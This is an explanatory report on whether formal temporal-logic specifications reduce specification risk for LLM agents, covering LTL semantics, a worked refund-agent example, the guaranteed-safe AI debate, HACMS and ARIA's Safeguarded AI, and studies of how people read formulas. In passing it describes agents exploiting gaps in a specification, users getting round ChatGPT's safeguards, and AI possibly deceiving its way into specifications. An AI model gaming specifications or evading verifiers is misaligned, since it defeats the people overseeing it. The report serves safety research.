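# Do formal logical task specifications reduce specification risk for general-purpose AI agents?

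## What is a formal task specification, and where can it fail?

A formal task specification is a formula with a fixed meaning that divides an agent's possible behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A program can check whether a record of what the agent did satisfies the formula, and any other program that follows the same rules will reach the same answer. An instruction in plain English, such as "refund customers who are entitled to it", leaves the reader to decide which behaviours comply.

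The logics used to specify tasks are much older than the agents. Amir Pnueli introduced the most widely used one, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 to reason about computer programs, and engineers later used it to plan robots' movements. Most recently, researchers have applied it to language-model agents, systems in which a language model chooses a series of actions, usually calls to outside tools such as a customer database or a payment service. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies in this area and groups them by purpose: deriving a formula from what people want, checking whether the agent's plan satisfies it, or intervening when it does not.

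Much of the work on formal task specifications aims to reduce specification risk, the chance that an agent does something the specification's author would reject because the stated objective differs from the intended one. (The author is the person or group whose wishes the specification should capture.) Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI, a research programme that seeks machine-checked proofs about AI systems, expect formal specifications to reduce this risk a great deal. Critics answer that many tasks cannot be expressed in logic, and that when they can, the difficulty tends to reappear elsewhere.

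### Propositions, traces and operators

A formula is built from propositions, such as "refund paid", that are each true or false at each step of the agent's work. One run of the agent produces a trace, the sequence of steps with the propositions true at each. The labelling function reports which propositions are true, and may be a database lookup or a neural classifier. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system for supervising agents. Its labelling function uses only mechanical tests, which check whether the agent called a given tool, whether an argument of the call matches a pattern, and whether a running count stays under a limit.

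A mechanical test can still be wrong about the world, because a log entry reading "identity confirmed" is one thing and the customer's identity another. Tying a proposition to the state of the world it should describe is called grounding. (Xiao and colleagues apply the same word to the narrower step of computing the labels.)

LTL adds operators that place propositions in time. Take a trace of n steps, and let p and q be any formulas. Then, at step i:

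- G p ("always") holds if p holds at step i and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually") holds if p holds at step i or at some later step.
- X p ("next") holds if there is a step i + 1 and p holds there.
- p U q ("until") holds if q holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- p W q ("weak until") holds if p U q holds, or if p holds at step i and at every step after it.

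The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) have their usual meaning. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 1. Both "until" operators, U and W, forbid something before an event. If the event never happens, a U formula fails, but a W formula still holds as long as p holds at every step.

These definitions are for traces that end, and they agree with those of Elkoussy and Perez (2026) in *AgentLTL*, another system for checking agents' tool calls. In the older convention, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) follow in a study of how people read LTL, traces run forever. That suits an elevator controller better than a customer-service session. The last step of a finite trace has no next step, so *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a "strong" X, which is false there, from a "weak" X, which is true. The list above uses the strong version. This choice can determine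 whether a specification rejects good work.

Signal temporal logic and reward machines are related to LTL and appear in the same debates. Signal temporal logic expresses requirements on measured quantities in real time, for example that a speed must drop below a limit within five seconds. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks an agent's progress through a task and gives reward as the right propositions become true.

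### A refund request, checked by hand

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles one customer's refund request. The shop wants it to pay nobody before checking who they are, and to pay refunds once they are approved. Three propositions will do: *verified*, the customer's identity is confirmed at this step; *approved*, the refund is approved at this step; *refund*, money goes out at this step. The specification is

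(¬refund W verified) ∧ G(approved → F refund)

The part before the ∧ is the verification clause, which forbids a refund until the customer has been verified. It uses W because some customers will hang up before anyone has verified them, which the shop accepts as long as it pays no refund. With U, every such call would violate the clause. The part after the ∧ is the payment clause, which requires every approval to lead to a refund at that step or later.

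Here are three possible runs, with a dash where none of the propositions is true.

| Step | Orderly run | Pays too early | Pays twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | verified | approved | verified |
| 3 | approved | refund | approved |
| 4 | refund | verified | refund |
| 5 | – | – | refund |

In the orderly run, verification comes at step 2, before any refund, so the verification clause holds. The only approval is at step 3 and a refund follows at step 4, so the payment clause also holds, and the run satisfies the formula.

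The run that pays too early satisfies the payment clause, because approval at step 2 leads to a refund at step 3. It fails the verification clause, because the money went out one step before the identity check, and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair this. A monitor can detect a breach of the verification clause as soon as it happens, and can even block the payment. But it cannot establish a breach of the payment clause while the session is still open, because the refund might yet come. Elkoussy and Perez leave clauses like the payment clause to a check after the run is over.

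The formula accepts the run that pays the refund twice, even though the shop loses money. Both clauses hold because verification precedes both refunds and the approval at step 3 is followed by a refund. The labels were right and the checker made no error, but the author never specified that the refund should be paid only once.

A natural repair is to add G(refund → X G ¬refund), which rejects the double payment by forbidding further refunds after the first. With strong X, which requires a next step to exist, the formula also rejects every run that ends with the refund. The orderly run passes only because it has a fifth step, in which the agent might be sending its closing message. Weak X avoids this problem, and so does a counter, such as ContrAgent's numeric test that caps the number of calls to a given tool. Either repair raises a new question about whether an order paid for with two cards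 may need two refund calls.

The meaning of a proposition is as easy to get wrong as the operators. *Approved* should be true only at the step when approval is granted. If the labelling function keeps it true for the rest of the session, the payment clause requires a refund at or after every remaining step, including the last, so the orderly run fails. Over an infinite trace, the same formula would require infinitely many refunds.

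### Too permissive, too strict

A specification is too permissive if it admits unwanted behaviour, and too strict if it rejects wanted behaviour. The refund formula is both.

Besides double payment, the formula accepts a run in which the agent verifies the customer and pays without approval, because the payment clause requires a refund after approval but doesn't require approval before a refund. It also accepts an agent that does nothing, and it has no propositions for the refund amount or the customer's order. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade agents' work, gives eight plain-language rules for a retailer's refund agent, including confirming eligibility before moving money, refunding exactly the authorised amount, and telling the customer only what the agent's observations support. The refund formula captures only the rule about identity and, at most, part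 of the rule about amounts.

More detailed formulas can close some of these gaps. *Soteria* (2026) has rules for retail agents that refer to the data inside a call. For example, the agent may look up an order only if an earlier lookup of the user listed that order as theirs. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the refund limit is $42. When the agent proposes a $50 refund after a proper approval, the monitor rejects the call before any money moves. The weakness of the two-clause formula therefore shows how much an author has to think of, not that formulas are weak in general.

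The formula is also too strict. Suppose the customer decides to keep the goods after approval. The agent should then close the request without paying, but doing so violates the payment clause, and paying anyway would satisfy it. An overly strict formula can therefore make an agent that follows it to the letter do something its author would reject, as well as cause needless refusals.

The standard terms for these defects, "sound" and "complete", have opposite meanings in different papers. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification "sound" if every behaviour it admits is intended, and "complete" if it admits every intended behaviour. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reverses the terms, so that a sound specification does not reject valid programs and a complete one rejects incorrect ones. Both papers give an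 example of a specification that is too permissive. The first describes a formula that accepts the answer "no such position" even when the position exists, and classifies it as complete but unsound. The second describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which always accepts an empty list, and classifies it as sound but incomplete. To avoid this confusion, this report keeps to "too permissive" and "too strict".

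More importantly, Dai and colleagues note that no automatic check can establish that a formula matches the user's intent, because only the user knows it. Lahiri likewise finds that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. A program can compare a trace with a formula, or one formula with another, but it has no access to the intent the formula was supposed to capture.

### Three places where the risk sits

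All this can be put into one inequality. Call the trace that the labelling function produces the reported trace, and the trace that would result if every label matched the world the true trace. For any run there are three possibilities. The reported trace violates the formula; or the reported trace satisfies it and the true trace does not; or both satisfy it. If the author would reject what the agent did, the run must fall under one of these headings, and under the last of them it is a run that truly satisfies the formula and that the author would still reject. The probability of a union is never more than the sum of the probabilities, so

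P(the author would reject the behaviour)
≤ P(the reported trace violates the formula)
+ P(the reported trace satisfies it but the true trace does not)
+ P(the true trace satisfies it but the author would reject the behaviour)

The refund agent commits a *violation* if it pays before the identity check. If an impostor passes the check with a stolen password, the log shows *verified* although nobody has confirmed who the customer is, and the refund that follows is a *grounding error*. Paying twice falls in the *specification gap*, the set of behaviours that truly satisfy the formula but that its author would reject.

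The derivation does not assume that the three kinds of failure are independent. The upper bound it gives can be loose, because a faulty label can make a good run look like a violation, and a formula that is too strict will count some welcome behaviour as a violation. The probabilities also depend on the agent and the setting. An agent that searches hard for shortcuts to satisfy a formula may end up in the gap far more often than a less skilled agent under the same formula.

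Whether a failure counts as a grounding error or as part of the specification gap depends on how the labels are defined. If the specification's author redefines *verified* as "the identity check returned success", the label is correct by definition, and accepting an impostor who passes the check is no longer a grounding error. The shop has still paid a thief, so the case now counts towards the specification gap. Because a machine can apply a formula only through its labels, it makes sense to treat the formula and the labelling function together as the stated objective. Specification risk then covers both grounding error and the specification gap, while violation is the agent's failure to do what the specification required.

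A verifier is a program that checks whether a system or plan satisfies a specification, given a world model, which is a mathematical description of how actions affect the environment. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation in the model is at most ε, and suppose the real environment differs from the model in some way that matters with probability δ. The chance of a violation in reality is then at most ε + δ. The proof establishes ε but not δ, which depends on how well the model matches the real environment.

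A proof that the agent will satisfy the formula also doesn't reduce the other two terms, the specification gap and grounding error. The specification gap consists of behaviour that satisfies the formula, so the proof cannot exclude it. Greenman and colleagues point out that, in practice, a tool will check the formula a user wrote even if the user misread it and wanted a different property. Grounding error is a little less clear-cut. A modeller could include the identity check in the world model and prove something about the true trace. But this would move the error into δ, because the proof would then rest on a premise about how often the check is fooled, which somebody would have to measure.

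Xiao and colleagues build this dependence into their notation. Each of their contracts pairs a guarantee, which the agent must meet, with an assumption about its environment, for example that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the assumption fails during a run, the outcome does not count as a breach by the agent. This is a reasonable way to assign fault, but it does not prevent a shop from losing money when its policy service approves fraudulent claims.

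Runtime enforcement checks actions against the specification as the agent works, and blocks or replaces those that violate it. This requires less of a world model than a proof does. But enforcement also relies on the reported trace, so it addresses only violations of the specification and leaves the other sources of failure unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proof limits the probability of violation to one in a million, grounding errors occur in 1% of requests, and 5% of requests end in the specification gap. The bound is then 0.000001 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.060001, or about 6%. In a million requests, that is up to 60,001 outcomes the shop would reject, only one of them from a violation. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would have no noticeable effect on the bound, while halving the gap would lower it to about 3.5%.

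The same arithmetic can also show a large benefit from a proof. If the agent broke its stated rules in 20% of requests without any formal check, again an invented figure, the bound would start at 26%, and a proof that removed nearly all violations would lower it to about 6%. This assumes that the other two terms stay the same, which they may not, since an agent that can no longer take one wrong route may find another. The value of a formula therefore depends on which term is large to begin with, and that has to be measured because logic can't determine it.

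### What changes when the agent is general-purpose

The refund agent is easy to specify because its author knew the task, could list the tools, and could decide that three facts mattered. An agent is general-purpose when nobody has fixed its tasks, tools or relevant facts in advance. Such an agent may get a refund request and then a request to reorganise a shared drive, for which *verified*, *approved* and *refund* are of no use.

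Existing systems mostly assume that the tools and procedures are known in advance. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), developers write a retail agent's specification from the tool descriptions, the business policy and the way each action changes an order, and they must revise it whenever a tool or policy changes. ContrAgent's library of contracts works unchanged across language models, but only for agents that share a tool interface. Elkoussy and Perez list as a limitation that their framework holds each run to a specification written beforehand, although procedures may need to adapt to what the tools return during the run.

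Every term of the inequality gets harder to control under these conditions. A proof needs a world model that covers tools the agent may not have encountered yet. Each new task brings new propositions, and each proposition needs a tested labelling function. The specification gap is likely to be widest on tasks whose failures the author has had no chance to study.

Some rules do apply across tasks. "Never send money without the owner's confirmation" makes sense whether the agent is booking flights or paying invoices, and an author could write it once for every tool that moves money. But such rules only limit what the agent may do. To state what it should achieve, a general-purpose agent needs a new formula for nearly every request from a person or another machine.

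## What do advocates of guaranteed-safe AI claim?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI make the most ambitious case for formal specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the programme. The paper, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to quantify how safe those systems are. It argues that testing alone can't do this, because testers may miss failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

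Their alternative has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Whatever the AI proposes takes effect only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification according to the world model.

### From world model to certificate

The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the states and observations that might follow. Formally, it returns a set of probability distributions, so a modeller can avoid guessing at exact probabilities. For example, a model of the refund service can list a customer hanging up and staying on the line as possibilities without saying how likely each is, and any proof must then cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and understandable.

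The specification takes in the world model and the agent's policy (its rule for choosing the next action from everything it has observed and done so far) and returns a number between 0 and 1. For the refund formula, this could be the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, that the agent's trace satisfies the formula. The proposal excludes scores with no upper limit, such as total profit, so that the agent can satisfy the specification completely and has no reason to push further.

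The verifier takes the same policy and model and outputs a range that must contain the specification's number. A shop might accept an agent only if the whole range is above 0.999999. The resulting certificate means that, in this model, this policy satisfies this specification with at least this probability.

The definition requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, because otherwise a proof based on the model would not apply to the real world. A footnote in the paper shows how the risk of model error accumulates. If the model is wrong with probability at most d at each step, a policy proven to meet the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − d)ⁿ. If d is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, δ, the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters,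 could therefore be as high as 63%.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks verifiers by strength, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. It counts only the top three levels as strong enough, because only these give a bound that holds after a finite amount of computation. Ordinary tests and automated attempts to provoke failures fall below these levels.

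### Where the specification comes from

The paper has a similar ranking for ways to obtain a specification.

| Level | What decides whether behaviour is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges |
| 2 | Rules in natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formulas in which neural networks link human concepts to physical states |
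| 5 | Modular specifications whose parts AI writes and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

The refund formula is at level 3. An agent that follows a company policy written in English is close to level 2.

The order reflects how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed. Level 4 can cover concepts that nobody knows how to define by hand. But the networks may make mistakes that a simple lookup would not, so moving up a level can add grounding error.

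Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI concede that harm is hard to specify. The first reason they give for fearing advanced AI is that people find it hard to specify a goal without leaving a substantial gap between what they wrote and what they meant, yet their own approach depends on such a specification. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the proof would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to read the beliefs of an opaque system. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

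A measurable proxy for harm can track it well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system starts optimising for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve this, because even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data fit many different reward functions.

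The paper's eight sample applications show the difficulty. The specification for translating code between programming languages is that the two programs are equivalent and that the new one lacks certain classes of vulnerability, which an expert could write in logic. The specification for a household robot includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, which only restates the problem.

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI answer that the safety of a whole system is sometimes easier to define than the correctness of its parts. Engineers can state in logic that a car must not collide with anything, even if they can't define what it means for the car's vision network to recognise a pedestrian. Some useful devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, need only narrow specifications. Advocates add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the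 objective. That is a fair point when comparing approaches, but it doesn't narrow the gap.

### Four claims with different assumptions

The case for formal specifications combines several claims, and one can be true while another is false.

Advocates claim, among other things, that people can inspect a formal specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect regulators and the public to examine safety specifications and challenge them, which they can't do when a developer trains and evaluates a system by opaque or secret procedures. This assumes that readers can tell what a formula means, which researchers have begun to test, and that the formula contains everything important. At level 4, part of the specification is a neural network, and reading the formula around it won't reveal what the network classifies as harm.

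Advocates also claim that a machine can check compliance with a formal specification. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people who rely on the proof don't have to trust whoever produced it. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. The claim assumes that somebody can find a proof, that the world model is adequate, and that the deployed system is the one the proof describes.

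The argument for reuse is mainly economic. Developers have to pay for thorough testing of every new AI system, whereas one specification and one verification method might serve many systems at a much lower cost for each. Developers would then be less tempted to cut corners. But the argument holds only if a specification good enough for one system is also good enough for its successor, and advocates' own remarks on Goodhart's law give reason to doubt this.

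Combining specifications can also be difficult. Two formulas can be joined with one symbol, but there may be no behaviour that satisfies both. If the shop adds the rule "never refund a customer who keeps the goods" to the refund formula, no run in which a customer keeps the goods after approval can comply. When a system has several components, engineers must also work out what each one has to guarantee, and some AI components have no formal specification at all.

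Finally, advocates say that the specification is independent of the system it is used to judge. The proof doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI or on whether anyone understands how it works. This assumes that the AI has no influence over the specification. But advocates expect AI to help write the models, specifications and proofs, because people are too slow without it. The proof checker will catch mistakes in the proofs but not in the specification.

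### The dispute over the guarantee

Advocates differ in how much they claim. Tegmark, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, suggested that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* claims less. She argues that the approach deserves serious investment, but denies that it would solve every AI risk. She was responding particularly to Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

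Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the whole architecture moves the problem into the world model. He would prefer people to work out directly what could go wrong.

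Ammann accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but she points out that a model can be true without being precise. For example, it can set an upper bound of 50 on a temperature without predicting the exact value. While the system runs, a monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge. This is a good answer wherever engineers can find bounds that are both true and tight enough to be useful. A model in which any customer might be an impostor, whatever the result of the identity check, would be true of the refund service, but nobody could use it to prove that an agent that ever pays a refund is safe.

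The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA synthesis. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't require such a prediction, because it would be enough to compare each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and to reject any sequence that could help a virus enter those cells.

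She acknowledges that this rule would also exclude some helpful gene therapies, so it is too strict by design. It is also too permissive if the aim is to prevent harm from DNA in general. Dickson notes that somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, and the specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' DNA example covers toxic chemicals as well as pathogens. A proof that a virus cannot enter a cell would not rule out CRISPR insertion or toxic chemicals. The narrower device in their paper, a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, avoids this problem because it is only meant to block those pathogens.

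Dickson adds that even a good model needs detailed measurements to start from. Google scientists' map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that complete measurements matter only if the model has to predict exact outcomes, whereas a bound can hold for a range of starting conditions.

He also reads advocates as promising failure rates of zero, and expects any real guarantee to cover only a short period. Ammann is right that the definition allows weaker results, such as a proof that the chance of failure is at most 1%. To work with short-term guarantees, she describes a design in which the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead. A cautious backup controller takes over if the advanced system is about to reach a state from which the backup could not recover. This design suits machines that can return to a safe state. A shop's backup could hold a payment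 for review, but it couldn't recall money already sent.

Dickson grants that AI will probably help to find proofs, but he sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling and specification, where he thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie. Ammann expects AI assistants to propose parts of a model and to produce counterexamples that show modellers what they have overlooked. But she doesn't want AI to write the models unaided, because its mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the standard itself.

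Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a proof cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and agrees that people would also need to trust the hardware.

Ammann concedes the most about specifications. She says that in guaranteed-safe AI, one specification will often define the states a system must avoid, and a separate one will cover its performance on the task. She thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on what individual people do. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She hopes to reach many fields by building many narrow applications. A general-purpose assistant takes its instructions in natural language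 and works for individuals, so these limits exclude much of what it does.

Some critics regard the limits as permanent. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental barriers, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every large problem of that kind quickly. But this result concerns the hardest cases, which engineers can often avoid. Steve Omohundro, an advocate of guaranteed-safe AI, makes this point in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems because engineers can design systems with verification in mind.

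Another commenter accepts this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server would require a description of every server it might reach.

### The precedent of HACMS

The best engineering precedent, the High-Assurance Cyber-Military Systems programme (HACMS), concerns a program's own behaviour. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran HACMS to build vehicles without many of the bugs that hackers exploit. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards explain in *The HACMS program* (2017) that researchers developed their methods on open, experimental vehicles, each paired with a restricted vehicle that only some of them could access. The vehicles included a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter.

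One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its designers proved that the code meets its specification, which rules out buffer overflows (writing past the end of reserved memory) and the use of memory that has already been freed. They also proved integrity and confidentiality, which roughly means that one program cannot alter or read another's data without permission.

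Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers (red-teaming) on real systems, including a manned helicopter. HACMS assumed that attackers would know the design and all the source code, so the protection was not meant to depend on secrecy. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, calls the method a "cyber-retrofit" and compares it to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes.

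Several features made these specifications manageable. A buffer overflow is a defect in almost any program, so a specification could rule it out without describing a mission. The propositions were about the contents of a computer's memory, which are much easier to define than whether a customer is who they claim to be. The programme also covered only remote attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. That assumption matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple and colleagues mention.

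HACMS therefore shows that formal methods can greatly reduce an important kind of risk when people can state precisely what must not happen. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended tasks, because even a perfect kernel does not stop a helicopter from flying to the wrong place if an authorised operator sends it there.

### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Under its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to demonstrate that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which let its outputs through only after verification.

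The plan changed in November 2025, when ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Because he now expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities as the specialised AI anyway, ARIA stopped the selection and moved the £18 million set aside for this work into software tools for modelling and proof.

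Dalrymple also widened the purpose of those tools from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. He cited HACMS as the precedent. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

Ammann, who had taken over as director by then, set out the new thesis in May 2026. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The gatekeeper plan needed specifications for a powerful AI system's outputs in many fields, whereas a verified firewall needs a specification for only one piece of software, which AI may help to write. Secure software would limit the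 damage a hostile or faulty agent could do, but it wouldn't make the agent's objective match what its user intended.

The new thesis is also close to Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must then understand and audit. The specification gap and grounding errors then make up more of the remaining risk. The programme is funding tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also treats the problem Dickson raised, matching a proof to the system it describes, as unsolved.

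Ammann briefly mentions that harm could be easier to specify if a specification limited the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened had the AI not acted. Suppose a power grid would have a blackout in 20 of every 1,000 winters if its AI controller did nothing. It might be impossible for any controller to guarantee no more than one blackout in 1,000 winters, but a limit on the blackouts that the controller adds would apply only to its own effects.

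There are at least two ways to make this comparison, and they can give opposite results. Suppose that in every 1,000 winters, the controller prevents 15 of the 20 blackouts but causes five in winters that would otherwise have had none. The total falls from 20 to ten, so the controller passes any test based only on the overall probability of a blackout. But it fails a test that allows it to cause only one blackout per 1,000 winters.

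Either version still needs a definition of the harmful outcome and a world model that can predict what would happen without the AI. That no-AI baseline can be unclear. If an AI is already driving a car, "doing nothing" might mean switching it off, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would be unsafe during a journey.

The refund agent shows another limit of measuring harm against doing nothing. An agent that never pays anyone does no harm by this measure, although it is useless to customers. Paying an impostor leaves the shop poorer than doing nothing would, but so does paying a customer who is owed the money. To tell the two payments apart, the specification must also define who is entitled to a refund.

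## Can people tell whether a formula says what they meant?

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI claim that people can inspect formal specifications. This is the easiest of their claims about specifications to test, because a test needs only a formula, a reader and a question about which behaviours the formula allows. Yet few researchers have run one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a decade of research on temporal logic and found 25 papers claiming that people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research in support, and none had anyone but its own authors interpret the specifications it produced.

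A formula from this literature sets one condition for behaviours in which a quantity z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491, and a different condition for all others. A reader can look up what each symbol means, but to judge the specification they also have to work out what a system that obeys it might do.

### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested this on 62 adults, 13 of whom counted as familiar with formal methods. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win for blue.

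They could answer that the specification was valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan could satisfy it and still lose. The last case is a small example of the specification gap.

Each participant answered practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They contained 17 to 49 symbols, which is short compared with the rules most mobile robots would need. Participants earned more money for correct answers.

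The 62 participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points and a standard deviation of 20 points between participants. This is better than the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. But half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, and there is no sign that the group did better than that.

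Participants leaned towards approval. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Someone reading the refund formula could easily do the same, thinking first of the orderly run, seeing that it satisfies both clauses, and concluding that the formula is fine. They would notice the double payment only if they looked for bad runs that the formula accepts.

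Approving a bad specification is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, which wastes time, because the verifier cannot detect faults in the specification it is given.

Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and the 13 who knew formal methods were highly confident in both. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with better scores (0.28), and some of the familiar participants did badly.

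Siu and colleagues detected no effect of format on accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. They could have missed a modest effect because individuals differed so much. Still, the result is evidence against unfamiliar symbols being the main obstacle, because the text version had replaced them with words. It is also a reason for caution about a proposal in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) to have language models give a plain English explanation of each formula they write.

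Older experiments offer a possible reason why words don't help. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and others found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often fell back on the habits of ordinary conversation, particularly when a specification referred to familiar things. For example, a reader who sees a proposition called *verified* can easily assume the formula establishes that the customer is who they claim to be, when its labelling function checks less than that.

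Siu and colleagues don't claim that we should expect 45% accuracy in real engineering work. The task was new to everyone, little was at stake, and participants didn't know how often a specification would be valid. Professional reviewers would also have more time and better tools.

### Making people show their work

If people miss faults because they don't search for losing plans, making them search should help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes a second experiment, in which Siu and four colleagues tried this with 55 adults. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". In two of the three groups, they had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked that each route satisfied the specification.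 The control group answered without having to draw routes.

Accuracy averaged 65%, with no significant difference between the groups. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so participants beat chance by about 15 points, compared with about 12 in the first experiment.

This is weaker evidence against the exercise than it appears. The groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Participants whose routes a program checked could also give up after three failed attempts and guess. Hurley and colleagues counted all such guesses as wrong, which would have lowered that group's score. The exercise itself was also limited, because three winning routes do not rule out a losing one.

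### Reading and writing LTL

Most participants in the capture-the-flag experiments were new to logic, but Greenman and colleagues studied people who had learned LTL. They began the project after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed it.

The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, which gave the researchers a list of likely misunderstandings. They then put the most revealing questions to 57 students from the following year's course, to 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, and finally to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. In these later rounds, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular traces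 satisfied a formula.

| Participants | Errors when reading a formula | Errors when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

A common mistake was to read U as W, forgetting that p U q requires q to happen at some point. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 did this at least once when reading formulas. Others believed that p has to become false once q becomes true. When writing formulas, people most often left out a G. Without the G, the payment clause of the refund formula would apply only to an approval at the first step.

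One question asked for a formula saying that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Several people wrote

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

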